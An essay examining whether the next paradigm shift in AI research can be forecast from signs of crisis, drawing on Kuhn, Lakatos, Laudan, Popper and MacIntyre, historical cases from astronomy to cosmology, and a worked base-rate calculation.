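# Can the next paradigm shift in AI research be forecast from signs of crisis?

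## What would it mean to forecast a paradigm shift?

A paradigm shift is a change in the basic framework of a field of research: its methods, its assumptions, and the past successes that newcomers learn to copy. The American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) made the term famous. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argued that such changes usually follow a period of crisis, in which researchers keep failing to solve problems they expected to solve and lose confidence in the framework. If he was right, a crisis might serve as a warning. The framework of artificial intelligence has changed at least once since the field began in 1956, and some AI researchers have placed bets on the next change. Whether anyone can forecast that change depends on what counts as a paradigm, what exactly is being forecast, and how often the warning signs turn out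 to be wrong.

### Kuhn's cycle

According to Kuhn, most research is normal science, in which researchers take the paradigm for granted and use it to solve puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares them to people doing a crossword, who assume that an answer exists and that finding it depends mainly on their own ability. A failure therefore casts doubt on the researcher before the theory. Kuhn called results that persistently fail to fit the paradigm anomalies, and a field will ignore them or explain them away for a long time. When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate to disrupt everyday work, researchers may lose confidence in the paradigm, and the field is then in crisis. Rival versions of the old theory multiply, and researchers become willing to try something new. If the field adopts a new framework, a revolution has taken place, and normal science resumes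 under the new paradigm.

The standard example is from astronomy. Ptolemy's system placed the Earth at the centre and computed the positions of the planets from combinations of circles. It predicted well, though never perfectly, and for centuries astronomers treated the remaining errors as puzzles. When they adjusted the circles to remove one discrepancy, another appeared elsewhere, so the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. By the early sixteenth century, more and more of Europe's best astronomers thought it was failing to solve the problems it was designed for. Copernicus complained that the tradition had produced only a monster, and put the Sun at the centre instead.

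Copernicus's system was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's. Aristarchus had proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC and won little support. Kuhn argues that in Aristarchus' day the Earth-centred system had no problems that a rival system might solve. By the sixteenth century it had many, and astronomers were willing to consider an alternative.

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes three ways a crisis can end. Sometimes normal science solves the problem after all. Sometimes the field gives up and leaves the problem to a later generation with better tools. In the remaining cases a new candidate for paradigm appears, and researchers never abandon the old paradigm until they have another to take up. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn also conceded that revolutions can happen without a crisis, which he now called only their "usual prelude". A forecaster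 who relies on signs of crisis can therefore raise false alarms and miss some shifts entirely.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, scholars still disagree about whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever occurred. Forecasters don't need to settle that dispute, because fields sometimes change their usual way of working and observers can tell when they have.

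### Some terms from AI

Today's AI is built on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, with a number (a "weight") on every connection between units. It takes in data and produces an answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and people don't specify which features of the data it should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image networks, whose first layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces and objects. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, nowadays on enormous amounts of data.

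A large language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text, typically by predicting what comes next. These models power chat systems such as ChatGPT. Most use a network design called the transformer, published in 2017, which estimates how relevant each part of the input is to every other part. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". The rest of the sentence shows that "it" means the road in the first case and the chicken in the second.

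Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the weights and similar numbers adjusted during training). Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between these quantities and performance, known as scaling laws, and companies have based their spending on them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year.

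Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and trains the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers have used automatic checks to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from this later stage of training and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from size alone.

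### How large is a paradigm?

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses of it in his book, and he admitted in the postscript that two quite different ones would remain after any clarification. A paradigm could be everything that a scientific community shares, or it could be the model solutions from which its members learn to do research. He also insisted that revolutions vary in size, and that one might involve fewer than twenty-five people and look like ordinary progress to everyone else.

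AI researchers use "paradigm" for both broad and narrow divisions of the field. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) describes only two paradigms in AI's history: a logic-inspired one, in which people write rules and symbols for a machine to reason with, and a brain-inspired one, in which a simulated network learns from data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the history into symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides language processing in much the same way and dates the move to neural networks to some time after 2010. Dhar explicitly applies Kuhn's scheme to AI and counts four paradigms. He separates large pre-trained models such as GPT-3 from earlier deep learning and calls the new paradigm "general intelligence". ChatGPT's arrival is therefore part of a paradigm shift in Dhar's scheme, but a continuation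 of deep learning in the three-paradigm one.

People also commonly use "paradigm" for something smaller. Many would call the transformer a paradigm, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the word to a training recipe in which developers first fine-tune a model on examples and then apply reinforcement learning. A revolution at this level could change how a specialist in training methods works, while a chip designer might notice only that the models had improved.

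The answer to a forecasting question can reverse depending on how large a change counts as a paradigm shift. The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Other people can bet on the same proposition in *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold. One trader gave up a bet against the transformer because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new network designs and work on better reinforcement learning. That would be a considerable change in how the field works, but because it would be a change in training rather than network design, it gave the trader a reason to expect the transformer to keep its lead.

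Some of these sizes of shift include others. Transformers are deep neural networks, so if the field gives up deep learning by 2035, it will have given up transformers as well. Whatever the evidence, a forecaster cannot consistently think the first event more probable than the second. Kuhn wrote in his postscript that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject, and that any study should begin by locating the group. To avoid inconsistent forecasts, a forecaster should likewise specify whose way of working is supposed to change.

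### Whether, when and what

Suppose a critic says that language models have hit a wall and that systems of some other design will soon replace them. The critic is making three forecasts, that a shift is coming, that it is near, and that a particular successor will win. Good evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

A prediction that a paradigm shift will come tells us little without a date. Kuhn held that an active field must change its paradigm eventually, and no length of waiting could prove him wrong. A deadline gives the prediction some content because it can then turn out to be wrong. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question close to the Frankle-Rush wager, with the same deadline, titled *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). At one point, nineteen forecasters gave the transformer a 98% chance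 of keeping its lead. But the question doesn't cover what would replace the transformer.

Anomalies are a poor guide to when a paradigm shift will happen. For sixty years after Newton's computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the Earth) was half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the law did not need to change. Newtonian physics also disagreed with the observed motion of Mercury, and a new theory, general relativity, eventually removed that discrepancy. Yet according to Kuhn, Mercury had played no part in bringing on the crisis that led to general relativity. An observer who knew of both anomalies could not have told which of them would matter, let alone when.

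Signs of trouble are an even weaker guide to what comes next. Describing a new idea in advance is close to already having it. Astronomers before Copernicus knew where Ptolemy's system went wrong, but those errors did not show them that the Earth moves.

A forecast of progress is also easy to mistake for a forecast of a paradigm shift. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In these scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. None of them determines whether the paradigm will change. The scenario of continued rapid progress allows for both extensions of existing approaches and new algorithms, and the fastest scenario assumes exponential gains "within existing paradigms". A stall would not necessarily lead to a shift either, because researchers keep using a disappointing method until they have a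 better one.

### What a useful signal would have to do

Economists have faced a similar problem with currency crises, although there the crisis is the event to predict, whereas in Kuhn's scheme it is the warning. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed watching a set of indicators and treating any that crossed a threshold as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. Lower thresholds miss fewer crises but produce more false signals, so they chose values that balance the two errors. The fixed window matters as much as the threshold, because without it a defender of the system could describe every false signal as early.

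A signal of a paradigm shift should be judged the same way. It should come early enough to be useful, and Kuhn's cases are only mildly encouraging on this point. In two of his three main examples, the exception being Copernicus, the breakdown came at most ten or twenty years before the new theory. The signal should also appear before a large share of shifts, and seldom appear when no shift follows. Finally, its value depends on the base rate, or how often shifts happen.

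Most people underrate the base rate, and an invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose that the chance of a paradigm shift in any given year is 10%. Suppose also that some signal, say open dissent among leading researchers, is present before 80% of shifts, and in 40% of the years that no shift follows. These numbers are purely illustrative. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of a shift once the signal has appeared:

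P(shift | signal) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18

For the same calculation in whole years, suppose 10 years out of 100 lead to a shift. The signal is present in 8 of those 10 and in 36 of the other 90. Of the 44 years with the signal, 8 lead to a shift and 36 are false alarms. A signal that is present before four out of five shifts therefore raises the probability of one from 10% to about 18%. If the signal is absent, the probability falls to 2 in 56, or just under 4%.

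Because the signal is twice as common before shifts (80%) as at other times (40%), it doubles the odds of a shift, from 1:9 to 2:9. To make a shift as likely as not, the signal would have to be nine times as common before shifts, which means appearing in fewer than 9% of quiet years. Two independent signals of this quality would raise the chance of a shift to about 31%. But dissent and stalled progress probably share causes, in which case seeing both would raise it by less.

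The base rate depends on how large a change counts as a paradigm shift. Dhar's four paradigms imply three shifts between the late 1960s and 2023, or roughly one chance in twenty each year, and the same signal would then raise the probability to about 10%. If only the shift from logic to learning counts, there has been one in seventy years, and the signal raises the probability to about 3%. Two people who agree about every sign of trouble in AI can therefore reach probabilities that differ threefold because they are counting different shifts.

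The economists' experience suggests that hopes should be modest even where data are plentiful. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that an early-warning system of this type anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports from Edison's later work that the approach can identify vulnerable countries, but has a high rate of false alarms and cannot give the exact timing of a crisis.

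Economists can count currency crises in many countries, but AI has had only three or four paradigm shifts, and fewer of the largest size. That is far too few to establish a figure like the 80% above. A signal that precedes only half of all shifts would still precede three in a row one time in eight. A figure like the 40% is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the years in which researchers complained and progress seemed to stall, but no shift followed. Historians of scientific revolutions start from the revolution and work backwards, so they have little reason to record such years.

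## Which signs of crisis have philosophers and historians proposed?

Kuhn gives the best-known list of warning signs at the end of his chapter on how scientists respond to crisis. He names four symptoms of a field that is leaving normal science: competing versions of the paradigm multiply, researchers become willing to try anything, they voice their discontent, and they turn to philosophy and argue about fundamentals. He noted that a field can show these symptoms whether or not a revolution follows. Other writers have proposed tests that depend less on the mood of researchers. These writers examine whether a theory's successive versions predict anything new, how fast a field is solving its problems, or whether science already implies that a technology will reach its limits.

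### The four symptoms

A paradigm splits into versions because researchers keep trying to repair it. Their first attempts to solve a stubborn problem stay close to the accepted rules. Later attempts change the paradigm in slightly different ways, and each partly succeeds, until practitioners no longer agree on what the paradigm is. Kuhn's example is chemistry in the 1770s, when chemists believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, yet metals gained weight when roasted. Chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, or that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. By the time Antoine Lavoisier began his experiments on gases, there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists studying gases.

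In physics, the same symptom, a proliferation of versions of a theory, appeared decades before any crisis. After about 1815, physicists came to accept that light is a wave in the ether, which they thought filled all of space. Their instruments should have detected the Earth's motion through the ether, but did not. Fresnel, Stokes and others then devised many conflicting versions of the theory in which moving bodies drag some of the ether along with them. According to Kuhn, there was no crisis until the 1890s, after physicists had accepted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and found that ether drag was very hard to fit into it. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. A prediction of imminent crisis based on the number of ether theories in 1850 would have been half a century early.

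Scientists who are willing to try anything push the accepted rules harder to find out exactly where they fail, run experiments just to see what happens, and propose speculative theories that they can give up easily. Kuhn thought the best illustrations came from the particle physics of his own day, such as the immense effort to detect the neutrino, a particle that hardly interacts with matter, and the radical proposal that some processes in nature distinguish left from right. He couldn't know how that field would develop, and it is still hard to say whether the symptom correctly signaled a paradigm shift. Over the next fifteen years physicists built the present theory of particles on the quantum theory they already had. The astronomer Horvath (2008), in *Dark matter, dark energy and modern cosmology*, lists the emergence of gauge principles, the symmetry rules central to the particle theory,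 among the smaller paradigm shifts, but anyone who expected quantum theory to be replaced would call the symptom a false alarm.

Open discontent is an even less consistent sign. Kuhn reports that in the thirteenth century King Alfonso X of Castile remarked that he could have advised God well on the design of the universe, about three centuries before Copernicus published his system in 1543. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli complained that physics had become too difficult for him and that he wished he had been a film comedian. Werner Heisenberg's paper opened the way to modern quantum mechanics only months later, and less than five months after his complaint Pauli wrote that Heisenberg had given him back his hope. Kuhn says such admissions are extremely rare, so their absence is weak evidence that a field is not in crisis.

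Researchers can normally do without philosophy, because they can copy model solutions without stating the assumptions behind them. When those solutions stop working, it can help to examine the assumptions. Kuhn notes that philosophical analysis of the existing tradition came before and during the rise of Newtonian physics, relativity and quantum mechanics, and that thought experiments played a large part each time. But people also argue about fundamentals when there is no crisis. In the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, Leibniz and others attacked Newton's idea of absolute space with arguments resembling the later case for relativity. They did not connect their criticism to any problem in applying Newton's theory, and physicists ignored it for well over a century.

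Of these four symptoms, Kuhn thought only the blurring of the paradigm, which then loosens the rules of research, occurs at the start of every crisis. He says that scientists often turn to philosophy in a crisis but by no means always do, so a forecaster who waited for all four symptoms would miss some crises.

### What in Kuhn counts against prediction

A forecaster can learn very little from counting anomalies, because every theory that still guides research has some. Kuhn argues that either no scientific theory ever faces a counterexample or all of them always do. The few theories that seemed to have solved all their problems, such as geometric optics, soon stopped producing research problems and became tools for engineers.

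Experts can disagree about whether a difficulty is a routine puzzle or a refutation. Joseph Priestley thought he had solved a puzzle within the phlogiston theory where Lavoisier saw evidence against it. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn recalls that Einstein found an inconsistency in early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary work to remove it. A forecaster who surveyed the best physicists of the time would have found them divided, and would still have had to decide whom to believe.

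Kuhn concluded that there is probably no fully general answer to what makes an anomaly serious, but he described several circumstances that matter. An anomaly may contradict a basic principle of the paradigm, as the failure to detect the ether did, or it may block something of practical importance, as errors in astronomy hampered the design of calendars. New techniques can also make an old anomaly urgent. The weight that substances gain when burned became a pressing problem when chemists learned to capture the gases that their reactions produced. Sometimes a problem becomes pressing just because it has gone unsolved for so long. Yet Newtonian theory was wrong about both the speed of sound and Mercury's orbit, and neither error caused a crisis. Experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, eventually resolved the error about sound.

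Once an anomaly causes a crisis, more and more of the field's leading researchers work on it, and some come to see solving it as their discipline's main task. An outsider could track this change in attention. But by then the crisis has already begun, and sometimes the new theory has appeared too. Lavoisier deposited a sealed note about his ideas with the French Academy in late 1772, less than a year after the first thorough study of weight changes in the phlogiston theory. Thomas Young published his first accounts of the wave theory of light when the trouble in optics was, according to Kuhn, almost unnoticeable, though it became an international scandal within a decade.

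In these two cases the crisis became visible too late to predict the breakthrough. Observers could still have used it to forecast the shift itself, since the new theories took years to gain acceptance. An observer of optics in 1810, for example, could have seen both the scandal and Young's alternative, and asked whether the scandal would help that alternative prevail. Forecasting a shift is easier at that stage than before any alternative exists.

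A crisis may not lead to a paradigm shift. For example, researchers eventually shelved the search for a mechanical cause of Newtonian gravity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kuhn describes three ways a crisis can end, only one of which produces a new paradigm, and he does not estimate how often that happens. Even an observer who recognised every crisis correctly would need to know this frequency to forecast a shift.

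Kuhn's concession in the 1969 postscript that revolutions can occur without a crisis also matters more for forecasting than it did for his own argument. He still thought such revolutions were rare, and he added that a crisis can start outside the field it affects. A new instrument such as the electron microscope, or a new law such as Maxwell's, may come from one speciality and cause a crisis in another. A forecaster who reads only one field's journals can therefore miss the origin of its next crisis.

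According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Nickles argues that a revolution can grow out of ordinary work that happens to open up a new area, without anyone having recognised a crisis. Max Planck's 1900 derivation of a radiation formula became a pillar of quantum theory over the next twenty-five years, yet Kuhn later found little reason to think that Planck was a revolutionary in 1900 or saw himself as one. If many shifts begin this way, forecasters will miss them even if they read every sign of crisis correctly, but nobody has established how many do.

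### Lakatos and new predictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) objected that Kuhn had made scientific change look like religious conversion. He wanted to judge theories by what they achieve, regardless of how their supporters feel about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he proposed judging a series of related theories together, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" of claims that researchers refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they may change. In Newton's programme, the core includes his laws, and the belt includes assumptions about the number, positions and masses of the planets. Predicting what the night sky will look like requires both. When a prediction fails, researchers adjust the belt and keep the core.

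This could excuse any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, added a test. A series of theories is progressive if each new version predicts an unexpected fact and at least some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. His example of progress was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, which it did in 1758. He considered Marxism degenerating because, he said, its supporters explained each failed prediction only after the event.

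To apply the test, a forecaster would list the successive revisions of a theory, write down what each one predicted that earlier versions and rivals did not, and check which predictions came true. The evidence is public and does not require guessing at the mood of the profession, but it may arrive late. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained Mercury's orbit the same way and searched for a planet they named Vulcan, which does not exist. Both revisions kept the core of Newton's theory and predicted a new body, so astronomers could tell the good revision from the bad one only by searching the sky.

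Lakatos accepted this limitation. He wrote that logic can show at once whether a revision predicts something new, but that confirmation may take an indefinite time. He also held that researchers recognise the decisive evidence against a theory only once they have a better one. A degenerating programme can also recover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can say at most that a programme looks unhealthy now and has poor prospects. That is useful evidence about whether a shift will come, but not about when.

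### Laudan and the rate of problem-solving

In *Progress and Its Problems*, a book of the late 1970s, the American philosopher Larry Laudan measured scientific progress by problem-solving. Like Lakatos, he judged large, long-lived bodies of work, which he called research traditions. A tradition's score rises with the problems it solves, weighted by their importance, and falls with its anomalies and conceptual difficulties, such as inconsistency. Laudan argued that scientists should accept the tradition with the best overall score, but that it can be reasonable to work on the one whose score is improving fastest. A young tradition with few results may therefore attract able researchers while the old one still has the higher score.

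A forecaster would look for an established tradition that is slowing down while a rival speeds up. The forecaster could measure this by fixing a list of problems and weights in advance and recording what each tradition solves every year. The result would depend heavily on the list, because supporters of a new approach often care about different problems from supporters of the old one, and each side would look better on its own list. A slowdown is also ambiguous. The remaining problems may be beyond the tradition's methods or just harder, or there may be few left, as in geometric optics. Another limitation is that the comparison can't begin until a rival exists.

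Laudan also disputed Kuhn's account of what changes in a revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that a field's factual claims, methods and goals can change sharply, but denied that all three ever change together. If he was right, a shift may take many years, and forecasters could disagree about whether it has already happened.

### Constant and the turbojet

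All these tests detect problems that have already appeared. In a 1980 book on the origins of the jet engine, the historian of technology Edward Constant described a kind that researchers can anticipate, which he called a presumptive anomaly. *An Evolutionary Perspective of Radical Innovation* (Carignani, 2018) quotes his definition. A presumptive anomaly occurs when the existing technology has not failed in any absolute sense, but assumptions drawn from science indicate either that it will fail under some future conditions or that a radically different system would do better.

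In the 1920s, aircraft with piston engines and propellers worked well and were still improving. But aerodynamic theory implied that well-streamlined aircraft could fly much faster than any then in service, and that propellers would become inefficient at such speeds as their tips approached the speed of sound. Other calculations suggested that engineers could build a gas turbine efficient enough to power an aircraft. Carignani dates this presumptive anomaly to roughly 1921 to 1937. In 1937, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran an experimental jet engine, up to sixteen years after the theoretical warnings.

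A presumptive anomaly can also help identify the successor. Theory showed the conditions under which the propeller would fail and suggested that turbines were worth trying. Kuhn's symptoms seldom do this, but he mentions one partial exception. Einstein could see that three separate anomalies, concerning radiation, the photoelectric effect and the heat capacity of solids, were connected before he had any replacement for classical mechanics.

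Experts at the time did not necessarily read the signs correctly. Carignani argues that engineers also learn what not to attempt from their shared understanding of a technology, and that outsiders often find the solution. Kuhn similarly observed that the inventors of new scientific paradigms have almost always been very young or new to the field, though he admitted that nobody had studied this systematically. Polling established experts might therefore be a poor way to find the next paradigm, even if they are right about the problem.

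Carignani himself doubts that the concept can guide decisions much, because it describes a state of affairs and not the process that leads out of it. His second example, the chip industry, supports this doubt. For decades chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law, but physics implies that they cannot keep shrinking transistors forever. In 2018 Carignani compared the industry to aviation before the jet, and reported that chipmakers' search for a radically new technology had essentially failed. In 2026 nearly all computing still runs on silicon chips. Constant also chose a technology that was replaced, so his case cannot show how often engineers find a way around a predicted limit.

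### A test on cosmology

Most of the cases so far come from people who already knew the outcome, but Horvath applied Kuhn's signs to cosmology while its future was still open. By 2008 cosmologists had two large discrepancies to explain. In the 1930s Fritz Zwicky had found that the visible matter in the galaxies he studied fell far short of the mass needed to hold them together, and astronomers came to call the missing mass dark matter. Then, in 1998, two teams reported that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected. This implied that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and cosmologists named the unknown cause dark energy. Horvath put ordinary matter at about 4% of the universe, dark matter at about 21%, and dark energy at nearly all the rest. The simplest calculation from quantum theory overestimates the amount of dark energy by about 120 orders of magnitude.

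Horvath went through the signs one by one:

- Researchers had isolated the anomaly, by working out where dark matter is present and by placing limits on how dark energy behaves.
- Philosophical and methodological analysis was flourishing, and he counted his own paper as an example.
- Alternative explanations had multiplied since 1998, each with few supporters.
- Leading cosmologists expressed despair and discomfort. One had called the situation "embarrassing".

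He also showed that the number of papers with "dark energy" in their titles had grown exponentially since 1998. He concluded that physics amply met all of Kuhn's conditions for a paradigm shift.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Normal science also involves measuring unexplained quantities more precisely, and Horvath concedes that one would expect such measurements under the existing framework. A paper that asks whether a field is in crisis adds to the count of philosophical papers even if it concludes that the field is not. He also writes that there was "no deep crisis" for supporters of the standard approach, who expected particle physicists to supply the missing ingredients. Above all, his forecast would be hard to refute. It has no deadline, and he says that either likely outcome would require an important paradigm shift, because new particles would transform particle physics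 and a new theory of gravity would transform cosmology.

The standard model of cosmology has survived since then, and it still combines general relativity with dark matter and a constant density of dark energy. Between 2013 and 2018 the team behind the European satellite Planck published detailed measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe, and a version of the model with only six adjustable numbers fitted them well. Detectors built to find dark matter particles had found none by 2025, but no rival theory of gravity had gained general acceptance either. New discrepancies have also appeared. Measurements based on nearby stars and supernovae put the present rate of expansion about 8% above the rate inferred from Planck's data. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI survey, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy is weakening over time. If these hints hold up,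 the standard model will need at least a revision.

Whether Horvath raised a false alarm depends on when the count starts and how large a shift must be to qualify. Kuhn's usual lead time between crisis and new theory was at most ten or twenty years. Twenty years after the 1998 discovery, no new theory had appeared, but if the count starts with Horvath's paper, the period runs until 2028 and the case is still open. Horvath also notes that the 1998 discovery ended a narrower paradigm, the long-held assumption that the constant now used to represent dark energy is exactly zero. By that standard, a small shift had already happened before he applied the checklist.

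Another physicist, Weigert (2023), reaches the opposite conclusion from Horvath. *Relativity and Quantum Theory* argues that Kuhn's concepts describe past revolutions well but give no clue to future ones. Weigert treats dark matter as an open question that does not seriously conflict with relativity, and the lack of a quantum theory of gravity as a hard problem within normal science. He thinks even the long dispute over what happens when someone measures a quantum system may not count as a true anomaly, since quantum theory keeps producing new technologies. Weigert considers only anomalies, so his argument does not rule out that other symptoms, such as discontent or multiplying theories, carry some information. But he and Horvath disagree about whether dark matter is an anomaly, and a forecaster would have to settle that before counting signs of crisis.

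The table sets out the signs with a way to observe each of them.

| Sign | How to observe it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competing versions of the paradigm multiply | Count published variants of the standard theory or method, and ask practitioners what the standard is | Ether theories multiplied for decades before there was a crisis |
| Researchers will try anything | Estimate the share of projects that break with accepted methods or have no predicted result | Ordinary exploration looks much the same |
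| Researchers voice discontent | Survey them regularly and collect public statements | Open admissions are rare, and have come anywhere from months to three centuries before the new theory |
| Researchers turn to philosophy and fundamentals | Count papers and meetings on the field's basic assumptions | Leibniz attacked absolute space some two centuries before relativity |
| An anomaly becomes the field's central problem | Track how many leading researchers work on it and what practical uses it blocks | The breakthrough may come first, as with Lavoisier and Young |
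| The research programme degenerates | List what each revision newly predicted and which predictions came true | Confirmation can take indefinitely long, and programmes can recover |
| Problem-solving slows while a rival speeds up | Fix a weighted list of problems and record yearly solutions | The choice of list can decide the result, and a rival must already exist |
| Science implies a future limit (presumptive anomaly) | Compare a technology's trend with what accepted theory allows | It gives no firm date, and engineers may find a way around the limit |

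## Can a new way of thinking be predicted before anyone has it?

Signs of crisis give few hints about what the next paradigm will be. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that no other evidence could help much more, because a full prediction of a new idea would already contain the idea. This argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who only has to choose among existing ideas, but that is also difficult because the winner may depend less on merit than on when each idea appeared and what it had to compete with.

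### Popper's argument

Popper (1902–1994) used the word "historicism" for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and predict its course from them. He attacked it in *The Poverty of Historicism*, and when the work appeared as a book in 1957 he added a short refutation to the preface. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, quotes its main steps, which are roughly these:

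1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

Nearly everything depends on step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, and the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The online magazine Mises Wire explains the contradiction he had in mind, which also goes into steps:

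1. Suppose that someone could rationally predict today a piece of knowledge that people will first gain tomorrow.
2. That person would have to know today what the piece of knowledge is.
3. But then people have it today, and nobody can gain it for the first time tomorrow.
4. So the supposition contradicts itself.

Popper applied this conclusion to historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge influences them, and he thought economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. The conclusion also concerns predictions of one's own future knowledge, so someone who already has an idea can predict that other people will learn it, as teachers do. A company that had secretly found a better way to train AI models could probably predict a good deal about what its competitors would be doing in three years. If it published the forecast, the competitors might start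 at once and make the date wrong. Popper called a prediction's influence on the events it predicts the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that helped bring about the events it foretold.

*Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that Popper's argument depends on a weak form of historicism. This may be because Step 1 is a general claim about what drives history, and because the argument only matters for the future if knowledge keeps growing. Assuming that it will is already a forecast about science, though not about what scientists will discover.

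### MacIntyre and the wheel

MacIntyre (1929–2025) gave a version of this argument about concepts instead of knowledge in *After Virtue* (1981). The book is mainly about ethics, but he also wanted to show that managers and social scientists cannot predict human affairs as well as their authority requires. He borrowed an example from Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that describing the wheel was inventing it, so nobody will invent it later.

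The general argument has four steps:

1. To predict an invention fully, you have to say what it is.
2. If the invention consists mainly of a radically new concept, saying what it is means working out that concept.
3. Working out the concept is making the invention.
4. So whoever predicts the invention fully has already made it, and it no longer lies in the future.

MacIntyre argued that radically new ideas cannot be predicted, and he expected people to object that Jules Verne predicted flying machines. He replied that anyone who understands birds and machines can combine the two ideas, so the flying machine was new but not radically new. He also distinguished foretelling something from having rational grounds to expect it, so a lucky prophecy would not refute his argument.

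MacIntyre's second argument, from mathematics, is much weaker. In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich system, whether it is provable. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could pick out which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years, even if it only had to find some of them. But Church's theorem only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement. It is compatible with a program that finds some provable statements, and with one that makes fallible guesses but does better than chance, which is all a forecaster needs.

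### How far the argument reaches

The Stone Age forecaster went wrong by naming the wheel. Suppose the forecaster had instead predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years. That prediction needs no new concept, and the forecaster might have had decent grounds for it, such as a growing trade in stone and several people experimenting with rollers. A forecast that researchers will replace the present paradigm by 2035 also needs no new concept. It may be wrong or have little evidence behind it, but it doesn't contradict itself.

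Virmajoki similarly replies that the arguments from unpredictability assume that the most important thing to know about future science is exactly what it will discover. Yet governments pay for expensive experiments on nuclear fusion without knowing whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, because they have good reason to think the experiments will help to settle the question. Virmajoki adds that the arguments assume radical changes are coming, which is one of the things a forecaster wants to find out. He recommends working out several scenarios of how science might develop, so that funders can prepare for each. Such scenarios can be useful, but they need probabilities to count as a forecast.

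People can partly describe a new idea before anyone has it. Nine years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued in *What Is Life?* (1944) that the material of heredity must be a stable molecule with an irregular structure, and that the structure must hold a code for building the organism. He didn't know which molecule it was or how the code worked, but he had identified some requirements that the answer would have to meet. Someone could do the same for AI by predicting, for instance, that AI systems in the next paradigm will learn from far less data.

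Popper's version has another gap. It shows that nobody can know a discovery in advance, but a forecaster can describe a possible result and estimate its probability without knowing whether it is true. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964, and someone could have estimated the probability of its discovery at any time before experimenters found it in 2012. The Higgs discovery was normal science, but the same reasoning applies to a radical theory once someone has stated it.

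That matters because many successful paradigms existed for years as minority views. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A forecaster in 1950 could have described moving continents without inventing anything, although some related ideas that geologists later accepted, such as new sea floor forming along ocean ridges, did not yet exist. Similarly, neural networks were a minority approach in AI for decades before they became the usual one. In such cases the forecaster has to estimate whether a known idea will win, and neither Popper's argument nor MacIntyre's rules that out.

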